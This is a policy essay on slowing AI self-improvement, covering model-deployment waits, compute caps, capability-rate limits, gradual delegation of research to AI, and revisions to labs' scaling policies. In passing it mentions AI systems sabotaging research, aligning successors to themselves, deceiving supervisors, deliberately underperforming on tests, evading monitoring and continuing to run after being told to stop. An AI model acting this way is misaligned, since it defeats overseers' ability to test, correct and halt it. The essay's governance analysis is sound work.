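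Lifland estimates from his modelling that postponing pretraining by six weeks slows progress by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, so the January run can begin with better methods than a November run would have had. The estimate covers only the postponed run, and moving more than 100 people off capabilities work may slow Anthropic by more than that. But Amodei justified the delay by the need for better security and alignment, so the fair test is whether those improve by January.

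### The case for longer waits

Gould and Bostock point out that the waits Amodei now proposes would gain far less than the extra year or two he hoped for in September. In their results, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days, and each day of a 60-day wait delays it by about 2.1 days. At the 60-day rate, a year's delay would take a wait of nearly six months. It would probably take a longer one, because the return seems to fall as waits get longer.

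In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a wait of perhaps nine months, for two reasons. It would lengthen the takeoff and postpone the point at which the AI doing the research could sabotage that research or align the next model to itself. The second benefit would hold even if superintelligence arrived only a little later, because people would still have nine months to study each model before it could influence a successor.

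A mandatory nine-month wait between model generations would not slow research to the speed of people working without AI. If the rule took effect in January 2027, Anthropic could still use Mythos Preview, which was helping its researchers considerably in March 2026.

The need for testing also favours a longer wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum delay that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models have faults that short tests are less likely to expose. A model that behaves well for an afternoon may behave badly during a task that lasts weeks, when hundreds of copies work together, or when it can draw on memories of earlier work.

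The main drawback of a long wait is the overhang it creates. A company under a nine-month rule would own models far better than those its researchers could use. Assuming AI's contribution to research doubles every four months, it could rise nearly fivefold overnight if the rule lapsed. Anyone who stole the newest weights could use them immediately. Lifland and colleagues expect limits on American companies to slow Chinese ones as well, since there would be less to steal or imitate, but a wait that does not restrict training would have much less of this effect.

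In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Romeo Dean judge such lags about as good as caps on computing power or slightly worse. They would ideally combine the two, with the cap slowing progress immediately and the lag mattering more in the long term.

### What a short wait still buys

A 14-day wait gives staff time to look for faults before a new model writes code or training data for its successor. Without the wait, they might find a fault only after the model had spent two weeks working on its successor, and they would then have to trace everything the model had contributed. Two weeks should be long enough to find crude faults but may be too short to find rare ones.

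Lifland also values the trial as practice. To comply, Anthropic has to decide when a model is finished, keep it out of some projects while allowing it in others, and deal with researchers who want it sooner. If a law later required a 90-day wait, the company would already know where these arrangements fail. This is a good reason to run the trial, provided Anthropic publishes what goes wrong.

A fixed wait ends on schedule, whatever the tests find. A company could discover during a 60-day wait that a model deceives its supervisors and still put it to work on day 61. Annawang notes that the wait could instead last until the model meets some condition. Amodei would separately give the government power to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

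### Should the public have the model first?

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds the condition that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Millions of users would find problems that a company's testers miss, and governments would see how capable the models had become. Patel fears that without such a rule the leading companies will keep their best models for themselves, since releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance their research. Preparing for release would add to the 90 days, so the total wait would be longer than Amodei's.

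Some employees of these companies believe their best models are too dangerous to release. Patel answers that such models are then far too dangerous to use for building their successors, and compares using them that way to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because it can't be trusted in the park. He is right about a model that might act against its developers, but the comparison works less well for misuse. A model that would help a determined stranger make a bioweapon may be unfit for release even if it works honestly for vetted staff. His rule would keep that model out of research until the company had solved a problem that those staff don't pose.

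Release during the wait also creates a loophole. If a rule binds only the developer, a rival could use the newly released model for its own research while the developer waits. Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier AI research. Elifland and romeo distinguish a lag on internal use from a uniform lag, which also covers outside use. A uniform lag would close the loophole, but customers would get new models later and the public would lose Patel's early warning.

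### What counts as a new model?

A wait between generations requires a way to tell when one generation ends, but companies increasingly update their models continuously. Annawang proposes attaching the wait to checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. The company would send an auditor a hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights, and could use that copy only for safety testing until the wait ends. Training could continue in the meantime.

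Suppose a company saves a copy of its model every Monday and its researchers must wait 30 days to use each copy. They would still get an improved model every week, with a constant 30-day lag and no long stops, and staff would have tested the same weights that the researchers received. If the wait instead started with the first copy of a model, the company could finish it on an early, weak version and then use a much stronger one that nobody had tested for long.

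Not every update needs a wait, and Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" leaves the threshold open. Which earlier model an update is compared with matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a model that has completed its wait scores 100 on some test, a gain of five points counts as significant, and the company makes three updates that score 102, 104 and 106. If the regulator compares each update with the one before, none has to wait. Annawang would compare each with the last model to complete its wait, so the update that scores 106 would have to wait. She would also penalize a company that wrongly claimed an exemption, and exclude models below a minimum level of capability.

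Elifland and romeo mention another version, which caps capability at the level the company's models had reached a set number of months earlier. If the period were nine months, a company could use a new model immediately as long as it was no better than the company's best model from nine months before. This would suit small, cheap models, and the regulator would not have to decide whether an update counted as a new model. But the rule would need a capability test that companies couldn't easily game.

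Annawang decided against blocking further training during the wait, because a block would lead developers to save fewer copies for testing and let better training methods pile up unused. The drawback is that a model that writes and grades its own training examples could keep improving itself, as long as nobody used the new version for anything else. A fingerprint of the weights also doesn't detect improvements to the software around a model. She would let the auditor release one named copy early to deal with a specific emergency, such as a harmful model already causing damage.

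### Checking who used which model

An inspector would have to establish that nobody used the new model for forbidden research. The rule doesn't mention computing power, but *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that this requires verified records of how a company uses its computing power, because the company could otherwise run the model on unmonitored chips.

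*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what such records might contain. For each internal use of a model, the company would log the user, the model, the amount of computing used and the research jobs launched. An auditor could then search for experiments started by a model still in its waiting period. The paper also defines capabilities work by its effects, so anything that helps capabilities counts, even if it also helps safety. That definition forbids writing a data filter during the wait, whereas Anthropic's wording depends on the aim of the research.

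By one estimate, extra safeguards could let an auditor keep the error in these records to about 6 percent, even if a company tried to cheat. That is probably accurate enough to enforce a cap on computing power, but it is less reassuring for a wait. A researcher who asks the new model which of ten experiments to run uses almost no computing power, and the answer may save weeks of work. Someone using the model legitimately for safety research could also learn a better training method from it and mention it to a colleague.

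## Can computing power or the rate of improvement be capped?

A company that obeys a waiting period can still use as many chips as it likes for research with its older models. A compute cap would limit how much computing power it could use, though the company could still speed up by using its chips better. A rate limit would restrict how fast measured capability could rise, whatever the cause.

### Moving chips away from research

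The most detailed plan for a compute cap comes from Dean and Larsen, who published it in November 2026. It has four steps.

The company first logs everything that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records its owner, chip type, hours, code and data, the agent that started it and any further jobs it started. For a customer's request, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on the exchange.

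The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, and people and AI classifiers together decide which jobs count as capability work. Capability work covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models to support any of these. The company also estimates how many chips were idle.

Next it publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its estimated error. It also publishes short descriptions of about 30 projects it classed as something other than capability work, chosen at random with bigger projects more likely to be picked. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear where a false statement carries a penalty, such as in financial disclosures. Finally, an outside auditor checks the figures.

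Their example company starts with almost two thirds of its computing power on capability work. The second column shows the same company after it moves most of that computing power to other uses.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64 percent | 19 percent |
| Serving customers, where the company trains on the exchange | 2 percent | 1 percent |
| Other service to customers | 19 percent | 51 percent |
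| Checking for misuse | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Other research, including safety | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Idle | 7 percent | 7 percent |

The first two rows count towards the cap, so the company goes from 66 percent to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable agreement. They published the plan quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

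The cap can produce the year's delay only if it starts on time and stays in force, all frontier companies comply, and research depends heavily on computing power. The start date already looks optimistic, since no company had adopted a cap by early December.

A cap set as a percentage also loosens in absolute terms as a company buys chips. If the company's total computing power triples each year, then after about 16 months 15 percent of the total will equal the 66 percent that its research used at the start. The company would still be behind where it would have been without the cap. A regulator who wanted to hold research at a fixed size would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap the amount of computing power instead.

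The August proposal from Lifland and colleagues would limit capability work indirectly, by requiring companies to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to customers and at least 25 percent to published safety work. At most 5 percent would be left for capability work. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from its safety work, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety. A company would have little reason to pursue a capability breakthrough on the chips reserved for safety if its rivals could read about it the same week.

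This replaces a hard judgment with an easy one, but it has drawbacks. Published work that improved capabilities would help every developer, including those outside the country. The example company would also have to more than triple its service to customers, probably by cutting prices sharply. That might please the public, and it would widen access to AI, but a company that lost money on each customer would have a strong motive to get around the rule.

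### Misclassified work and undeclared chips

According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that there are no other chips.

The first part depends on the definition of capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still slows progress when companies relabel their projects to escape it. They say that counting everything an AI company does would work, but they reject this because it would leave no computing power for safety research or customers. They would still rather count a harmless project as capability work than miss a harmful one. They also ignore activities that use little computing power, which makes sense for a compute cap but doesn't address the researcher who asks a new model one very valuable question.

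Even good auditors will misclassify some computing use, and a tight cap needs better auditing than a loose one because the same error is larger relative to the cap. Suppose the 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve means six percentage points of a company's total computing power. Under a 15 percent cap, a company that exploited the whole margin could put 21 percent into capability work, or 1.4 times the legal limit. Under a 5 percent cap, it could put in 11 percent, more than double the limit.

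Undeclared chips are harder to rule out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026 and found that frontier companies did not yet use most of it. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, about 3,200 H100s, or roughly one in 6,000 of that total, could carry out 10²⁶ operations in a year. An auditor who knows every chip in a company's own data centers could still miss chips it rents, or work a partner does elsewhere.

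In December a forum user worried in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models, or already could. The user was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have taken more. Both may be right, but a small hidden cluster is much better at copying a known method than at finding a new one, because research needs many experiments and most of them fail. An undeclared cluster is therefore a bigger threat to a treaty on dangerous models than to a cap on a frontier company's research.

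### Whether fewer chips still mean slower progress

The amount of computing used to train a model has become a poor guide to what it can do. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms rather than more computing. He said a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss quite capable models and had left the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

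A lower threshold would soon need lowering again. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that better algorithms make each operation about 3.5 times as effective every year, slightly more than Scher and colleagues assume. At that rate, a regulator would have to cut the threshold by about 70 percent a year to hold capability constant.

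Estimates like this may overstate what would happen under a cap, because some methods help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, matching the resulting model with the old methods would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁵. That is a gain of only 2.5 times, and it is the relevant figure if training runs can't grow. Davidson thinks the bias is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and training runs don't grow much in that time.

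Improvement in algorithms is a strong reason not to rely on a ceiling on training runs, but a weaker objection to Dean and Larsen's cap, which also covers the experiments used to develop better algorithms. McCandlish himself still considers computing power an important basis for AI research. Lifland argues that slowing this research matters more than delaying training runs, because unused methods pile up if only the runs are delayed.

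How much the cap would slow research depends on how strongly research depends on chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume the strongest dependence. They measure capability by the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes half the time. In their model, a model's time horizon depends on its training computing multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, *A*. Algorithms improve according to

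d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ,

where *E* is the computing power spent on experiments, λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find. After a while *A* settles at a growth rate of λ/β times that of *E*. If training and experiments grow together, the growth of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth of computing. Halve one and you halve the other.

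They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share methods but differ in training computing. With one common slope, computing explained about 91 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon within each family and test. They don't consider this evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the line bends a little at the top. Under OpenAI's projections, in which the growth of computing slows from about 2028, the model's forecast date for month-long tasks moved from 2029 to 2033.

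The equation leaves out researchers, both human and AI. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this omission rules out an explosion driven by software alone, the case where a cap is most needed. Tadepalli's formula includes labour and gives it slightly more weight than computing. Simulations based on the AI Futures Project's takeoff model give results between these two. They suggest that a company whose research computing fell to a tenth would progress about six times more slowly than one whose computing stayed level, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

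These models can all be applied to the same cut, from 66 percent of a company's computing power to 15 percent, a reduction by a factor of 4.4.

| Basis | Effect of the cut |
|---|---|
| Tadepalli's formula, if research labour is unchanged | Software progress about half as fast |
| Takeoff simulations, scaled down to the smaller cut | Overall progress about a third as fast |
| Tadepalli's formula, if agents do nearly all the research and their number falls with the chips | Software progress less than a quarter as fast |
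| Whitfill and colleagues, if total computing triples each year | The old rate of progress eventually returns, about 16 months behind |

These calculations are rough, but the cap slows progress considerably in all of them. The effect grows as agents take over research, because agents need chips to run. Better algorithms have weakened limits on single training runs much more than they have weakened limits on a company's whole research effort.

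### A speed limit in points per year

Capping the rate of improvement requires a way to measure it. The usual candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced extended reasoning, compared with 6 points a year for models without it.

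Suppose a law allows the frontier to rise by 7 points a year, starting from the 162 that Claude Fable 5 scored in June 2026. The ceiling is then 169 in June 2027. If a company finishes a model that month that scores 171, the simplest response is to bar the company from using or releasing it until the ceiling reaches 171, about three and a half months later. A stricter law could also require a safety case, or reduce the company's computing power for research until it is back on schedule.

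The ceiling has to be the same for everyone rather than a limit on each company's own rate of improvement. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. A limit on each company's own rate would have slowed Anthropic while it was catching up with models that already existed. It would also protect whichever company was ahead when the law took effect.

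Measurement error is a bigger difficulty. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, so a model that really stands at 169 could easily score 171 and one at 172 could pass. If the regulator acts only when a score exceeds the ceiling by 3 points, companies gain about five months of permitted progress. The problem is worse if the law compares two models, since both scores are uncertain. With independent errors of 3 points each, a measured rise of 7 points could be anything from about 3 to 11. (Some of the error probably cancels out, because the models take many of the same tests.)

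Over four years the permitted rise would be 28 points, so the same error would matter much less. Rate limits are therefore more reliable over years than over months, but a rapid takeoff might last only months.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on the index used. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives scores of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 149 for its later reasoning model o3, a rise of 22 points. In Epoch AI's table, the rise is 18 points. At 7 points a year, the four-point difference equals about seven months of progress. The date when progress sped up also depends on the analysis used, and another Epoch AI analysis puts it in April 2024 instead of September.

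Companies normally want high scores, and may train a model on questions that resemble the test. Under a rate limit they would have the opposite incentive, because raising a model's score without otherwise improving it would use up their allowance. A company might neglect whatever the index measures and concentrate on what it leaves out. If the index consisted mostly of mathematics and programming puzzles, for example, a company could improve its models' judgment about which experiments to run, the skill that matters most for self-improvement, and barely raise its score. Lifland and colleagues would include private tests, which make it harder to train for the index or to avoid what it measures, but a company would still know roughly what any sensible test would cover.

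A company could also hide a capability that the index does measure by giving the model less time to think or poorer tools during the test than its own researchers use. The model itself might also underperform on purpose. An auditor needs access to the best version of the model, and enough time and skill to find out what it can do. A model that passes a fair test in June may be much more capable by September if someone builds better software around it, so the test would have to be repeated, ideally with the tools the company's own staff were using.

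### Measuring prediction instead

In November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed comparing models by how well they predict text after pretraining, a measure that doesn't rely on tests of particular skills (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A model gives a probability to each piece of text, or token, that actually comes next. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a better model has a lower loss. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent, its loss would be 0.69 with natural logarithms.

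Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. These limits would be checkpoints on the loss scale, but the same scale could also be used to cap the rate of improvement.

Loss is attractive partly because, according to Lorica, it has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He published his company's own curve in reply, but he considers loss a flawed basis for a limit, largely because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards.

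Loss can be a poor guide to a model's capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Scores on Epoch AI's index rose 27 points over the same period. A limit on loss alone would have allowed nearly all of that increase.

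Since then the two measures have diverged the other way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Measures of finished models' capability showed no comparable acceleration, and researchers disagree about why. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code, so part of the change might be an artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts it. A regulator would have had much less reason to raise the alarm in 2026 if it had relied on a capability index instead of loss.

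The losses of different companies' models can't be compared directly either. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, provided both companies used the same passage.

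Deliberate manipulation is harder to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss is infinite and complies with any limit on it. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, and could be unsure whether an unusual training method was a trick at all. Larsen and colleagues also think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome a limit on loss, because it would slow progress somewhat and companies could add to it later.

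Kaplan warns that such a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Anthropic would therefore measure what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the research AI does, and would also have independent evaluators inside the companies. Lorica also wants more attention paid to evasion of monitoring and AI's share of the research. These two measures don't track speed, but they give some indication of whether people could still intervene if capability rose faster than the index showed.

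No single number seems reliable enough to trigger penalties automatically. Measurements are more useful for adjusting a compute cap, as in the August proposal. If the legal target were 7 points a year and the index rose by 10, the regulator could raise the minimum share of compute for customers from 70 to 72 percent, cutting the share left for capability work from 5 to 3 percent. A misleading score would then make the cap somewhat too tight or too loose, and the regulator could correct it after the next measurement. But the correction would affect only future research, and the company would keep the models and methods it had already developed. The regulator would therefore need to measure often and leave a margin below any capability level it considered dangerous.

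## Can many small steps of automation cross a line nobody chose?

A limit on AI research works only if somebody notices when a company reaches it. In its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects self-improvement to come through many compounding improvements rather than one breakthrough, and finds no consensus on which signs should prompt intervention.

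Some people worry that a company could lose control to AI without anyone deciding to give it up. They argue that each time the company hands another task to AI, the step is reasonable given what it has already handed over. If agents write the code, letting them run the tests changes little, and if they run the tests, letting them choose the next one saves a day. Together, these steps might take control away from people even though no single step does.

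Suppose staff catch 90 percent of serious faults, and each new delegation of work to AI reduces that share by a twentieth of its current value. After 20 delegations, they would catch about 32 percent. A manager who compared each step only with the previous one might have approved all 20.

The argument resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle. Taking one grain from a heap of sand still leaves a heap, so it seems that you could take away every grain and still have a heap. It is just as wrong to conclude that because one delegation doesn't matter, no number of them can. Delegations also differ from grains of sand, because one delegation can change the costs, skills and habits that influence the next. And the puzzle comes from the vagueness of the word "heap", while a loss of control has practical consequences that are not vague, such as agents continuing to run after staff order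 them to stop.

### How one step leads to another

Competition gives every company a reason to take the next step before its rivals do. Amodei warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the company's October prospectus to mean that "closing the loop" is its core business plan and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do so. Under that pressure, a researcher who wants people to keep doing a task has to justify the delay.

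Loss of skill makes a step of automation harder to reverse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. The developers were learning something new, so the results probably apply more to junior staff than to researchers who already know their systems well.

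Review can become a formality when there is too much to read. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. Fewer comments could also mean better code, and frontier companies may work differently. But the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he "barely" looked at raw code any more, and that colleagues were losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if its staff can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and reviewing less is the easiest way to remove that bottleneck.

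People's sense of what is normal can also shift. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite known problems with the rubber rings that sealed its booster rockets. Engineers had expected the rings to suffer no damage. When one came back eroded in 1981, they analysed the damage and judged it tolerable, and the flights continued. As later flights came back with worse damage, the engineers widened the range they considered acceptable. On the cold morning of Challenger's launch, a seal failed and seven people died. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of damage the normalization of deviance, and concluded that most of those involved had been following the rules. An AI company could make the same mistake if it treated every month without a disaster as evidence that it could safely check less.

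Laws can change in a similar way. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), explained how one legal step can lead to another that many supporters of the first would have opposed. The first step may make the second cheaper. Once a city has installed cameras to deter crime, for example, adding face recognition software costs little. People may also come to think that whatever the law permits must be acceptable, or may not bother to resist a change that seems small. A law that let agents launch small training runs could lead, in all these ways, to laws that permit larger ones. The same mechanisms can also make rules stricter. For example, a tighter limit costs less to enforce once independent evaluators already work inside a company.

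### Lines that companies drew for themselves

Company safety policies are a useful test of this worry because they set thresholds in writing before models reach them. They usually promise that if a model can do some dangerous thing, the company will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and revised it several times. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* records the October 2024 wording.

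| Version | Threshold for AI research | What Anthropic would do on reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or dramatically speed up scaling | Protect its models from theft by non-state attackers, and probably by states |
| March 2025 | Two separate thresholds: the entry-level researcher, and the dramatic speed-up | For the first, protect against non-state attackers and show that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels; for the second, at least protect against states |
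| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue security research, keep and analyse full records of AI development, test alignment and publish reports |
| July 2026 | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI probably helps to double the overall pace of progress | The same |

Anthropic also changed how it tested for the threshold. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, explaining that its best tests changed too often to fix beforehand. It instead required a reasoned case that a model was far enough below the threshold. A critic objected in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that the company could already "retroactively declare red lines green" under the first policy, and that the new one depended on its leaders' personal judgment.

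For a time, Anthropic had a simple test under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It could rule out both research thresholds if a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Models then got better at such tasks. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level-researcher threshold, but conceded that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the company removed that threshold.

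This timing is what someone worried about small steps would expect, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic removed the line because a model was about to cross it. The lower threshold would also have been the more useful warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

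The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves another gap. It does not count the pace threshold as met if AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes. If progress from all other sources halved and AI doubled what was left, the overall pace would stay the same and the company would not have met the threshold, even though progress would now depend heavily on AI. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend need not lead to further acceleration, which is fair for a threshold about speed. But people could lose control of the research without it getting any faster. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

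OpenAI and Google DeepMind also changed their wording. In December 2023 OpenAI defined its highest level, "critical", as a model that could do AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding a way to double computing efficiency. In April 2025 it redefined that level as either a superhuman research agent or a sustained fivefold speed-up in development, so that a new generation of models takes about four weeks instead of five months. OpenAI promised to halt development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards, a stronger response than Anthropic's. But the speed-up had to last several months, so a company using that test alone could develop three or more generations before it had to stop.

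Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, gave a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of its lower threshold. Its 2025 versions compared AI progress with historical rates, and defined full automation as AI being able to replace any team of the company's AI researchers at a comparable cost. All three companies ended up with thresholds based partly on the speed of progress.

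### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's first policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures can't keep up with more powerful models. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed this commitment. It kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stronger future ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

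Anthropic's main reason was the common objection that rivals would carry on if it stopped alone. The February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

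Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an accompanying post. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for instance, its models passed most quick tests, so Anthropic could not rule out that they were dangerous, but the results did not prove that they were. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had also moved slowly. And no single company could provide some of the safeguards, such as security against the most capable states, which the research organization RAND considered "currently not possible".

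Many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some of them now consider such promises by any AI company worthless. Williams and Freund are less harsh in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They note that earlier versions of the policy already let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a threshold without equivalent ones. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had reached a threshold could trigger a costly pause. They prefer an openly weaker policy to a strict one that Anthropic wouldn't follow, but they fear that other companies will copy the weakening without the new reporting duties.

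Their defence is reasonable, but the change in the default matters. Anthropic used to need an exception to continue without the required safeguards, but now it may continue unless special conditions apply. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it keeps a significant lead. It would also delay to match its competitors' safeguards if all those near the frontier could make a strong case that they had contained the risk. OpenAI is so close behind that the first condition probably doesn't hold, and the second depends on what rivals do.

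Anthropic chose to cross this line. Its board must approve every revision, the company logs the changes, and the news media reported this one. The small-steps argument fits the company's research practices better, because no board vote decided how much of the research Claude should lead.

### A threshold met on expectation

On November 10, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met the new threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the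 policy's threshold is met if the company either observes or expects a doubling of the pace.

Anthropic had been close to the twofold threshold for months. In August it reported that early indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than twofold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. It thought it plausible that the company had already passed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against this. The company's filings also became more candid. In October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened.

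That admission is a good reason to act on forecasts, since a company that waits for certainty will decide late. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing expected measurements for future models, and the filing doesn't identify those models or give the acceleration expected from them. Even with access to the redacted evidence, METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The secrecy matters less than usual here because Anthropic had little to gain from declaring the threshold met. Outsiders would have much more reason to doubt a forecast that it had not been met.

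Reaching the threshold did not automatically change the pace of research. Anthropic plans to respond by recording all important AI development, searching the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, doing ambitious security work and testing its models' alignment. These precautions are sensible, but none requires it to slow down. According to Williams and Freund, the February threshold matches how Anthropic had already defined the "dramatic acceleration" in its 2025 policy. Under that policy, Anthropic would probably have needed protection against theft by states before training or using the models it had in mind, unless it invoked the escape clause. It adopted the delays and the 14-day wait later in November as separate decisions, and could just as easily have chosen not to.

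### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from companies to whole societies. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, institutions lose a reason to serve people, and those that keep relying on people fall behind. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies might need its citizens as little as some oil states do. People would then have less economic power, and so less political power to change course. This could happen without any AI seeking power or disobeying anyone. A ban on self-improvement wouldn't prevent it either, because companies could keep handing ordinary work to the models they already had.

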